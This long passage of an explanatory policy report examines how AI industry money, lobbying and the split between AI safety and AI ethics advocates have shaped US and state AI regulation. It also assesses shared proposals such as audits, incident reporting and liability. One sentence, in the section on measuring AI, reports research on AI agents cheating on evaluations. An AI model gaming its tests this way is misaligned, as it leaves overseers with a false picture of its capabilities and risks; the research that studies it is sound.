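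Spending on a candidate who is certain to win can make sense if the aim is to gain her goodwill. A super PAC can also influence politicians it never targets. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending partly sends "a signal to other politicians". A super PAC's win rate would not reflect this influence if, for example, a legislator quietly dropped an AI bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was.

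### Do donations and lobbying change votes?

Studies have not consistently found that campaign donations change how members of Congress vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 of them in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three-quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect on votes or seemed to push them away from what the donor wanted. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, was more confident about the AI money, telling The Texas Tribune that it "will certainly have an effect" on how members vote.

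Researchers struggle to tell whether political money changes politicians' views, because donors usually support politicians who already agree with them. Public First spent nearly $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who later helped outline the SAFE AI Act, but that doesn't show that the money changed her mind.

The evidence that donations buy access is stronger. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet the people identified as donors. Because the offices were assigned at random, existing political agreement can't explain the difference.

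AI companies and their executives gave $108,887 to House Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,300 to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. Both men were certain to keep their seats, so the donations make more sense as a way to get a hearing from whichever party wins than as an attempt to decide an election.

Lobbyists with access to legislators can change a bill's wording even if they don't change the final vote. Amy McKay (2020) compared lobbyists' written requests with amendments to the 2010 health care law and found that senators were more likely to propose what a group wanted if its lobbyists had given them money. California and New York fit this pattern, as both passed frontier AI laws only after legislators had cut penalties or removed stricter duties that industry opposed.

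Money also helps the side that wants no change. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington. The richer side didn't reliably win, but on most issues policy didn't change. Opponents of a federal AI law can succeed by delaying it, because its supporters have to win at every stage.

The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. It argues that big donors tend to get the policies they paid for while the public's concerns "take a back seat". The total includes money from Anthropic, which wants more regulation than Andreessen does, so it isn't a measure of spending to oppose AI laws.

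A 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gives this claim some support. After accounting for the preferences of wealthy people and interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on the outcomes of 1,779 policy questions. Critics later showed that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of those questions, and that the rich won only slightly more often when they disagreed. The study shows that popular policies often fail on other subjects too, but it doesn't prove that donors are blocking AI regulation.

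### Is public pressure already working?

Supporters of regulation can argue that public opinion is already changing policy and that Congress is just slower than the states. States have passed binding laws, the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium, and Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI, held a White House meeting on safety weeks before the midterms.

Events in September 2026 support only part of that argument. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. But Florida, which has a Republican government, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Trump's accord with the companies was voluntary, which suggests he felt enough pressure to do something but not enough to accept a law.

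Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms. This suggests that investors took the election seriously, although share prices move for many reasons. AI was rarely the main subject of a campaign, so newly elected members of Congress can reasonably conclude that voters wanted lower prices or a check on Trump more than an AI law.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

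Each explanation predicts something different about the next Congress:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Money blocks regulation | Members who receive AI money, or fear becoming a target, support fewer strict bills than similar members do |
| Voters care too little | Bills move forward when AI rises in voters' priorities, even if companies keep spending as much |
| Pressure works slowly | Members from places that rejected data centres start to support binding rules, and leaders schedule votes |

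Congress has held almost no recorded votes on binding AI safety rules, so researchers cannot yet compare how members voted before and after they received AI money. They have more co-sponsorships to study, since members had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress by October, according to a count cited by POGO. A fair comparison would have to match members by party, district and earlier views on technology, because the super PACs chose whom to support.

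Close elections could help researchers study the effect of AI money. A candidate who wins with AI money by a few hundred votes is probably similar to one who loses by a few hundred, so the outcome is partly random, as in an experiment. But comparing such candidates would mainly test whether AI money puts different people in Congress. To find out whether donations change the minds of sitting members, researchers would need to compare their positions before and after the donations.

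Lobbyists' influence on the wording of bills will be the hardest to measure. Companies have to disclose how much they spend and which subjects they lobby on, but not the amendments they ask for. If a strong audit rule disappears from a bill in 2027, the public may know which companies lobbied on the bill without knowing which of them asked for the rule's removal.

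## Whether division among advocates holds regulation back

Lobbying against regulation is easier when its supporters are fighting each other. Arnold and Toner (2024) argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that this was happening in Washington. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

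Arnold and Toner argued that "doomers" and "ethicists" both had some influence and agreed that AI needed rules, but that their feud kept them from uniting. By attacking each other, the two camps were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". Arnold and Toner pointed to dozens of stalled bills and to Chuck Schumer's AI forums, which had produced few concrete recommendations beyond more money for AI. They proposed policies that both camps could support, such as outside audits.

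They also conceded that regulating AI over industry's objections was always going to be hard. Their claim is therefore difficult to test, because the bills might have stalled even if the advocates had been united. There is good evidence that the camps were divided, but much less evidence that the division changed what legislators did.

### How the quarrel began

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter lists 31,810 signatures. The first work in its footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They warned that language models produce fluent text without understanding it and repeat the prejudices in their training data.

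Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose paper the letter cited, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* by accusing the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". They wrote that the letter ignored harm that was already happening, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live far in the future is a moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies that build AI to the machines.

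Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the paper, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..." according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The two sides agreed more on policy than on most other things. The institute's letter also called for independent audits, liability for harm and watermarks on AI-generated media. Gebru and her colleagues supported watermarks and agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI alone. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products generate. But they thought the people most affected, such as migrants, artists and gig workers, should have a say, and they distrusted academics who depended on Silicon Valley funding.

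Some advocates were already cooperating by October 2023, when the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice (now Encode) published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both current and future harm. Encode had started in 2020 with an ethics campaign against a California ballot measure to replace cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms.

### The distraction argument

Many ethics advocates believe that warnings about extinction take attention, money and talented people away from existing problems. The journal *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, the journal called such narratives unconstructive "fearmongering". Some critics add that the warnings suit technology companies, since an executive who talks about superintelligence may avoid questions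 about biased hiring software.

Some safety advocates have the opposite complaint. Arnold and Toner write that many of them treat existing harm as trivial compared with the disasters they fear. To these advocates, if AI could kill everyone, an expert who spends a year making loan decisions fairer is working on the wrong problem.

Both complaints assume that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different kinds of harm.

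As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harm. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm.

One contrary result came from the second study, where the existential headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harm would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests. The effect disappeared in the third and largest study, and people in all of that study's groups thought immediate harm was more likely than catastrophe.

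*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants answered questions after reading a few headlines and could rate both kinds of harm as serious, while a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far when it cites the experiments and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

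The evidence is mixed on whether attention to extinction risk has drawn institutions away from other AI problems. Biden's AI order of October 2023 came after months of publicity about the risk of extinction from AI, yet it covered discrimination, fraud and jobs as well as frontier models. Two days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, much of it on problems ethics advocates care about. But the British government devoted most of its AI Safety Summit that week to extreme risks.

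Ethics advocates have had more success in Congress than safety advocates. The TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses one of their concerns, sexual deepfakes, while no frontier safety bill has become law. Safety advocates may still have taken up hearings and staff time that ethics bills needed.

### Researchers who rarely write together

Roytburg and Miller looked for the split in academic research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about AI safety or ethics. They mapped co-authorships among these papers, leaving out authors with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the ties were between researchers in the same camp. If two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, about half of the ties would be within the same group.

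Other figures in the same paper make the split look less severe. Of the 4,564 authors it mapped, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the two fields fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence on a few people would exist even without a split between the fields.

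*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, research organisations and individual authors. The ethics papers were mostly about discrimination and injustice, while the safety papers were more about technical failures and control. Both fields also studied unexplained decisions, unreliable tests, malicious use and weak governance.

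The two sets of papers have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound similar. One of the two researchers sorted all the papers alone, from titles and abstracts, so another reader might have categorized them differently.

They also describe four ways in which the camps can handle their differences:

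- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** people avoid the subject.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** both sides attend the same meetings but pursue separate agendas.
- **Critical bridging:** they work together on shared problems and state openly where they still disagree.

Arnold and Toner's claim is about confrontation, and the 2023 exchange over the pause letter was confrontational. But advocates could also lose influence by ignoring each other, which would be much harder to see.

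Neither study can show what happened in politics. Civil rights coalitions and trade unions, which do much of the ethics camp's lobbying, rarely publish at machine-learning conferences. Researchers who have never written a paper together can still sign the same letter to Congress. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left lobbying and funding out of their analysis, though they acknowledge these may be the main causes of confrontation.

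### Who fought over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better test because groups had to take sides on an actual bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The version a committee considered that June required developers to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing it if the risk was unreasonable. It also required them to be able to shut the model down and, from 2028, to pass an outside audit.

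The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed 39 supporters of Wiener's bill in June 2024. Many were safety groups or small technology companies, but the list also included the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation. One of the bill's three sponsors, Economic Security Project Action, campaigns mainly on economic inequality. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it.

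The committee also listed 21 opponents, all of them companies or business associations. Two would have dropped their opposition if Wiener had amended the bill. AI Now and Gebru's institute, DAIR, two of the strongest critics of extinction warnings, were on neither list. They may not have registered a position on a state bill, but there is no sign that they lobbied against it.

The fight over the bill intensified over the summer. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill and that a16z ran the most intense campaign against it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would "stifle" innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Lovely, who favoured the bill, notes that a16z had invested in Li's start-up.

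Some of the bill's opponents made arguments that sounded like the ethics camp's. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". In Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said a more useful bill would address "specific near-term harms".

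This is the best evidence for Arnold and Toner's claim. A Democrat can more comfortably reject a safety bill if respected researchers have already called the danger imaginary. But Lofgren also argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for such a law, and opponents can call a future disaster hypothetical without anyone's help. Lovely reports that Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors said they were much more worried about catastrophes than about extinction.

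The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In September the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. A group of business and free-market organisations asked for a veto in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

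Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them for important decisions or in high-risk settings. Ethics advocates also care most about how people use AI, but the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same objection months earlier, when it said the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". The Chamber later listed the veto among its "major policy wins" (CalChamber 2024).

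Advocates therefore had enough support to get the safety bill through the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He had already heard from two large unions and a national women's organisation, so a letter from AI Now or DAIR probably wouldn't have changed his mind. The bill also doesn't seem to have kept other AI laws from passing. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes.

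### From SB 53 to the 2026 House drafts

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Li was one of the group's three leaders. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which the state Senate first approved by 37 votes to 0. The Assembly committee listed Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology's effects on workers and tenants, among the bill's supporters.

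SB 53 had more visible support from the ethics camp than SB 1047 did, and it became law. But it was also much weaker, without the earlier bill's audits or its ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom may have signed it because it required less of developers, rather than because advocates were more united.

Both camps have taken part in the main state and federal fights since 2024:

| Fight | Safety groups | Ethics groups, including unions | Result |
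|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Sponsored and supported it | Some supported it; others asked for changes or registered no position | Passed, then vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Sponsored and supported it | Some supported it | Became law |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed it | Opposed it | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Leading groups criticised it | Unions and consumer groups criticised it | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill |

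AI safety and AI ethics advocates criticized the June 2026 draft for different reasons, but both groups put pressure on its sponsors, who then narrowed the ban on state laws.

The two camps have continued to cooperate on other subjects. Three safety groups signed the AFL-CIO's April 2026 letter on workplace surveillance and civil rights. In September, safety and consumer groups sent the Senate a joint letter. Others in the two camps have worked together even though Gebru and her colleagues would probably still reject much of what the Future of Life Institute believes about superintelligence.

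Some of the sharpest public disagreements in 2026 have been among safety advocates, over the FRONTIER Act and whether Anthropic deserves their support.

### Whether unity would have changed the result

Arnold and Toner's claim fits 2023 and early 2024 better than the years since. It does especially little to explain the Senate talks of September 2026, which stalled because senators disagreed about federal powers and preemption with an election weeks away. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat whose objections mattered most, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, much as the advocates did in their joint letter. There is no public evidence that a quarrel among advocates influenced the talks.

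The advocates' victories don't prove that unity works either. Republican governors and conservative activists also fought the 2025 moratorium, and they probably mattered more to a Republican Senate than any AI advocacy group did. Groups that oppose a bill for different reasons can also block it together, but writing one is harder because they have to agree on what to give up.

A closer alliance could still help. Unions and civil rights groups have millions of members and long relationships with legislators. Safety groups have technical experts and, through Public First, more money for elections. Arnold and Toner argue that unlikely allies can have outsize influence in Washington. A senator might well notice, for example, if a flight attendants' union and the Center for AI Safety asked for the same audit rule.

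An alliance between safety and ethics advocates could also lose votes. In the next Senate, Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end debate on a contested bill. A conservative who supports audits of frontier models may refuse to vote for them if the same bill lets people sue over biased hiring software. But dropping the civil rights provisions, as House sponsors of the 2024 privacy bill did, can lose the support of advocates who wanted them without winning enough Republicans.

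A split among advocates could do the most damage over preemption. A sponsor could offer safety groups strong federal audits in return for supporting a bill that overrides state laws on hiring and chatbots, which matter more to ethics groups. If safety groups accepted, ethics groups would have good reason to fight the bill. No major safety group has publicly offered that trade, and several have opposed preemption even when it covered only frontier developers.

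The feud probably weakened advocates' message in 2023 and 2024, and it gave opponents of SB 1047 a convenient argument. It was not the main reason the bill failed, and there is little evidence that it has held back Congress since then.

### What evidence would decide the question

Researchers could test the claim with an experiment on congressional offices, much as Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get more meetings. Every office would receive the same summary of an AI bill, but with different endorsements. Some would be told that safety groups support the bill, others that both safety and ethics groups do, and others that safety groups support it but ethics groups call it a distraction. If the last version made staff much less willing to meet the bill's supporters, Arnold and Toner would have a strong case. Researchers should analyze Republican and Democratic offices separately,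 since an endorsement that attracts one party may put off the other.

California's committee records list the groups for and against each bill, so researchers could check whether bills backed by both safety and ethics advocates pass more often than similar bills backed by only one camp. They would have to account for how strict each bill was and how hard industry fought it. Otherwise, the passage of a weak bill like SB 53 could make unity look more effective than it is.

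Interviews with legislative staff could show whether conflicting advice from advocates ever led a member to drop or delay a bill. Staff might rather blame advocates than admit that a company changed the member's mind, so researchers would need to check their answers against emails and earlier drafts of the bill.

Researchers need different evidence to test the distraction argument. They could count the congressional hearings, agency staff and foundation grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after March 2023. If work on discrimination shrank as work on catastrophic risk grew, the ethics camp's complaint would be much more convincing than it appears from the surveys. If both grew, the two camps may have been helping each other.

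## Policies that both groups could support

AI safety and AI ethics advocates can support the same bill without settling their argument about extinction. Legal scholars call it an "incompletely theorised agreement" when people back the same decision for different reasons and leave their deeper dispute unresolved. The drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights this way, despite having very different ideas about where rights come from.

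These agreements are most useful when a problem is urgent and the disagreement behind it won't end soon. Safety and ethics advocates can both support outside audits, for example, without persuading each other of their reasons. A safety advocate might want audits because a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and an ethics advocate might want them because a hiring program rejects disabled applicants.

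But the parties never work out how far their agreement goes, so it may collapse when the technology or the politics changes. They may also stop arguing too early and miss a policy that both would have preferred. The most likely failure is vagueness, because everyone can endorse "responsible AI" and then find out, when someone drafts a bill, that they meant different things by it.

In 2024, Arnold and Toner listed six proposals specific enough to test: government expertise, better ways to measure AI, outside audits, incident reporting, disclosure and liability. They didn't expect any of these to be easy or the list to be a complete plan.

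### Government expertise

Arnold and Toner wanted higher public-sector pay, properly funded agencies and faster hiring. Officials who can't test a model have to rely on the developer's account of what it does, whether they are worried about weapons or unfair lending.

The best test of progress is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The office changed its name again after Trump told agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

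CAISI evaluates advanced models, mostly under voluntary agreements with their developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people in Washington rate CAISI's technical staff highly, but that its British counterpart has more than three times as many. NIST has 93 positions for all its AI work, and the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would add 34, all to expand CAISI. The request lists senior AI research scientists at $169,279 a year, far below what leading AI companies pay.

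The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out everything the administration has assigned to it. Its answer was more than five times CAISI's current funding:

| Budget figure for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Fiscal 2026 funding, including a federal technology loan | About $15 million |
| House Science Committee bill, June 2026 | $20 million |
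| Trump's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress estimate | $84 million |

Besides its money problems, CAISI has lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that CAISI still had no permanent leader in November and that its officials had started reporting informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials there. Closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention, but critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

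CAISI has also become more secretive. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments. CAISI has since released some findings on Chinese models, but Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that it no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in those models.

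No one has to follow CAISI's advice, either. According to Transformer, CAISI had little influence in June, when the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Safety and ethics advocates would probably both support a stronger, more independent office, but they would disagree about its job. CAISI's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks CAISI should concentrate on, but doesn't mention discrimination. CAISI's listed duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If Congress gave CAISI $84 million for its current tasks, that would do almost nothing for someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program. Ethics advocates would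 get more from investigators at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission who understand software.

### Measuring what AI does

In 2024 Arnold and Toner called existing AI tests rudimentary. Companies mostly tested their own models, used methods that others couldn't repeat, and could choose the most flattering results for their marketing. Regulators need reliable tests before they can set limits.

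NIST has done research that is useful to both groups. In 2019 it tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Civil rights groups could cite those results to argue against police use of the technology. More recently, NIST's AI center, CAISI, has studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which matters to safety advocates because a dangerous model might pass a test by cheating.

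The 2027 budget request includes $11 million for rapid testing of new models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. But the request would shrink NIST as a whole. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows funding for its laboratories falling from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI could grow while other measurement work shrinks.

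The camps would also measure different things. A safety test looks for the most dangerous thing a model can do, usually in a laboratory. A discrimination test compares what happens to different groups of people when an employer or a bank uses the system, so it requires the employer's or bank's records. The administration has already taken a side by telling NIST, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. Congress could approve more money for AI testing with both camps' support and fund only the tests that safety advocates want.

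### Audits and New York City's hiring law

Arnold and Toner compared AI companies that test their own products to students "grading their own homework". They suggested that federal agencies could require an outside auditor's certificate for some of the AI they buy. They also proposed a public body to supervise the auditors. Congress created a similar body for accountants in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and it inspects accounting firms and can fine them for careless work.

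Audits have made more legal progress since 2024 than most of the other policies on the list. Illinois will require them for large frontier developers from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would do so nationally. But audits for catastrophic risk and audits for discrimination test for different things. An auditor could confirm that a company protects its model from theft and checks whether the model helps with weapons, but miss that the same model gives older job applicants lower scores. An auditor of hiring software would compare selection rates in an employer's records. The two audits require different experts and would often involve different companies.

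A supervisory body could still serve both groups by setting common rules on auditors' independence, their access to documents, and the publication of audits. New York City's experience suggests what those rules need to include.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires covered employers to publish a yearly bias audit and give candidates at least ten business days' notice that they use an automated tool (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Fines start at $500. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool even if its published audit shows large disparities.

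Wright and colleagues recruited 155 student investigators to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audits from only 18 employers, and only 13 notices to candidates. Employers judge for themselves how much a tool influences their decisions, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

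In a December 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer protection department had found one. The department promised to adopt most of his recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

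The city's law therefore shows how an audit rule can fail even if auditors do their job well. A better law would make every employer above a certain size declare whether it uses such tools, and would pay officials to check the answers. Frontier audits should avoid part of this problem, because a computing threshold is harder to dispute than a judgment about how much a tool influences a decision, and regulators would have only a few companies to watch. These audits could still fail if the regulator never reads the reports.

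### Reporting incidents

Volunteers already collect news reports of AI accidents in public databases, but they can't make a company answer questions. Arnold and Toner wanted a government-funded public system with the power to investigate, like the one for aviation. Safety advocates hope such a system would help them learn from small failures before a big one, while ethics advocates hope it would show that what looks like one person's bad luck has happened to hundreds of others.

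California, New York and Illinois have since adopted rules requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents, though only California's is in force. The House Science Committee has approved a bill for a voluntary federal programme to track AI flaws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Arnold and Toner expected companies to resist a mandatory system, as they had in cybersecurity. In March 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, but officials still hadn't finished the detailed rules at the start of 2026.

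The two groups disagree about what counts as an incident. The usual threshold for frontier AI, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, excludes most of the harm that concerns ethics advocates. Suppose software wrongly denies 1,000 disabled people home care worth $20,000 each. Their combined loss is $20 million, a fiftieth of the threshold, and a lost benefit isn't property damage. The state agency using the software also isn't a frontier developer, so it wouldn't have to report the harm even if the threshold were much lower.

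Two separate lists of reportable incidents would work better than lowering the threshold for everyone, which would flood a security office with complaints about benefits and loans. Developers could report escapes, thefts and dangerous abilities within days, while agencies and companies that use AI to make decisions could report errors affecting more than, say, 100 people. Both kinds of report could go into one database with one set of investigators. The second duty would face much more opposition, though, because Congress would have to impose it on many more organisations.

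### Disclosure

Developers know far more about their models than legislators do. Arnold and Toner suggested requiring developers to disclose training data, internal test results and how they manage risk. California now requires some disclosure of each, but under separate laws. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 covers training data. At the federal level, the House Science Committee has approved a pilot programme on documenting models, but participation would be voluntary.

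Both groups can easily agree on disclosure until they have to decide who should read the information. A report on how a model could help make a virus might be dangerous to publish, so safety advocates generally accept that officials should see details the public can't. But someone whose rental application was rejected needs to know that a program scored her and which facts it used. A confidential report wouldn't tell her this, and even a long public report on catastrophic risk could leave it out.

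A single law could require disclosure in two stages. The developer would tell a landlord or employer what it had tested the system for and where it performed badly. The landlord, for example, would then tell the tenant how the system affected the decision. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act would have worked roughly like this. Its abandonment suggests that businesses that use AI will fight the second requirement harder than frontier developers will fight having to produce a safety report.

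### Liability

Arnold and Toner thought both camps already broadly agreed that developers of unreasonably dangerous AI should pay for the damage it causes. Companies have less reason to prevent harm from AI if nobody has to pay for it. Arnold and Toner pointed to cybersecurity, where years of unclear liability had left software makers with weak incentives to fix their products.

Progress since 2024 has been slow. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. This helps people harmed by a chatbot or agent, but they still have to prove the rest of their case. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue developers under federal product liability law, but it hasn't passed.

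Many safety advocates can accept a bill that lets only attorneys general sue, but ethics advocates want injured people to be able to sue too. Letting more people sue makes a bill more expensive for business and harder for Republicans to support.

The camps also need different remedies. A guaranteed minimum payment would help a rejected job applicant, but not the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer. Congress has addressed this risk in nuclear power since 1957 by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance. Operators now must also contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, and in return the law limits what they owe. A similar scheme for AI would make insurers inspect laboratories, but it would not help the applicant. The limit could also anger advocates who want companies to bear the full cost.

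### Whistleblowers, children and state laws

Whistleblower protection may unite the camps better than anything on the 2024 list. Both have seen employees face consequences for speaking up. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She says Google fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. In 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had threatened to take back valuable shares if they criticised it after leaving. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

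Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. An employee punished for reporting a problem could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to court. She could get her job back and twice her lost pay. The bill would cost the government little and wouldn't set rules for how companies build their products.

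How a law defines protected reports still matters. California's SB 53 mainly protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, which wouldn't help an engineer who found that a lending model was biased against Black borrowers. Grassley's bill covers reports of serious dangers to public safety and of any violation of federal law in developing or using AI, so it would protect the engineer if the bias broke federal lending law. That protection would shrink if a future administration persuaded courts or Congress to abandon disparate-impact claims.

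Child safety attracts more voters and more conservatives. Ethics advocates want to protect children now, and safety advocates could gain a precedent. If Congress makes companies test chatbots before teenagers can use them, it will have accepted that some AI needs checking before release. However, privacy groups may object to the age checks, and such a law wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally.

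Opposition to broad preemption also unites the camps, though overriding only frontier safety laws would cost ethics advocates much less.

### The case against an alliance

Some advocates have good reasons not to join forces with the other group. Coalitions tend to weaken their demands until every member can accept them. "Mandatory audits" looks strong in a letter signed by 50 groups, but unless the letter specifies what auditors must look for, a bill's sponsor can choose the least demanding version and still claim the coalition's support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one community may also borrow the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while keeping its own priorities unchanged.

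Money adds to the mistrust. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. An ethics advocate who sees concentrated corporate power as the root of the problem may not want an ally whose budget depends on technology fortunes. But the foundations that pledged $200 million for public-interest AI work in 2023 also included one created by eBay's founder. Anthropic's gift is harder to defend than a donation from an old fortune, because the company would have to obey the laws that Public First Action campaigns for.

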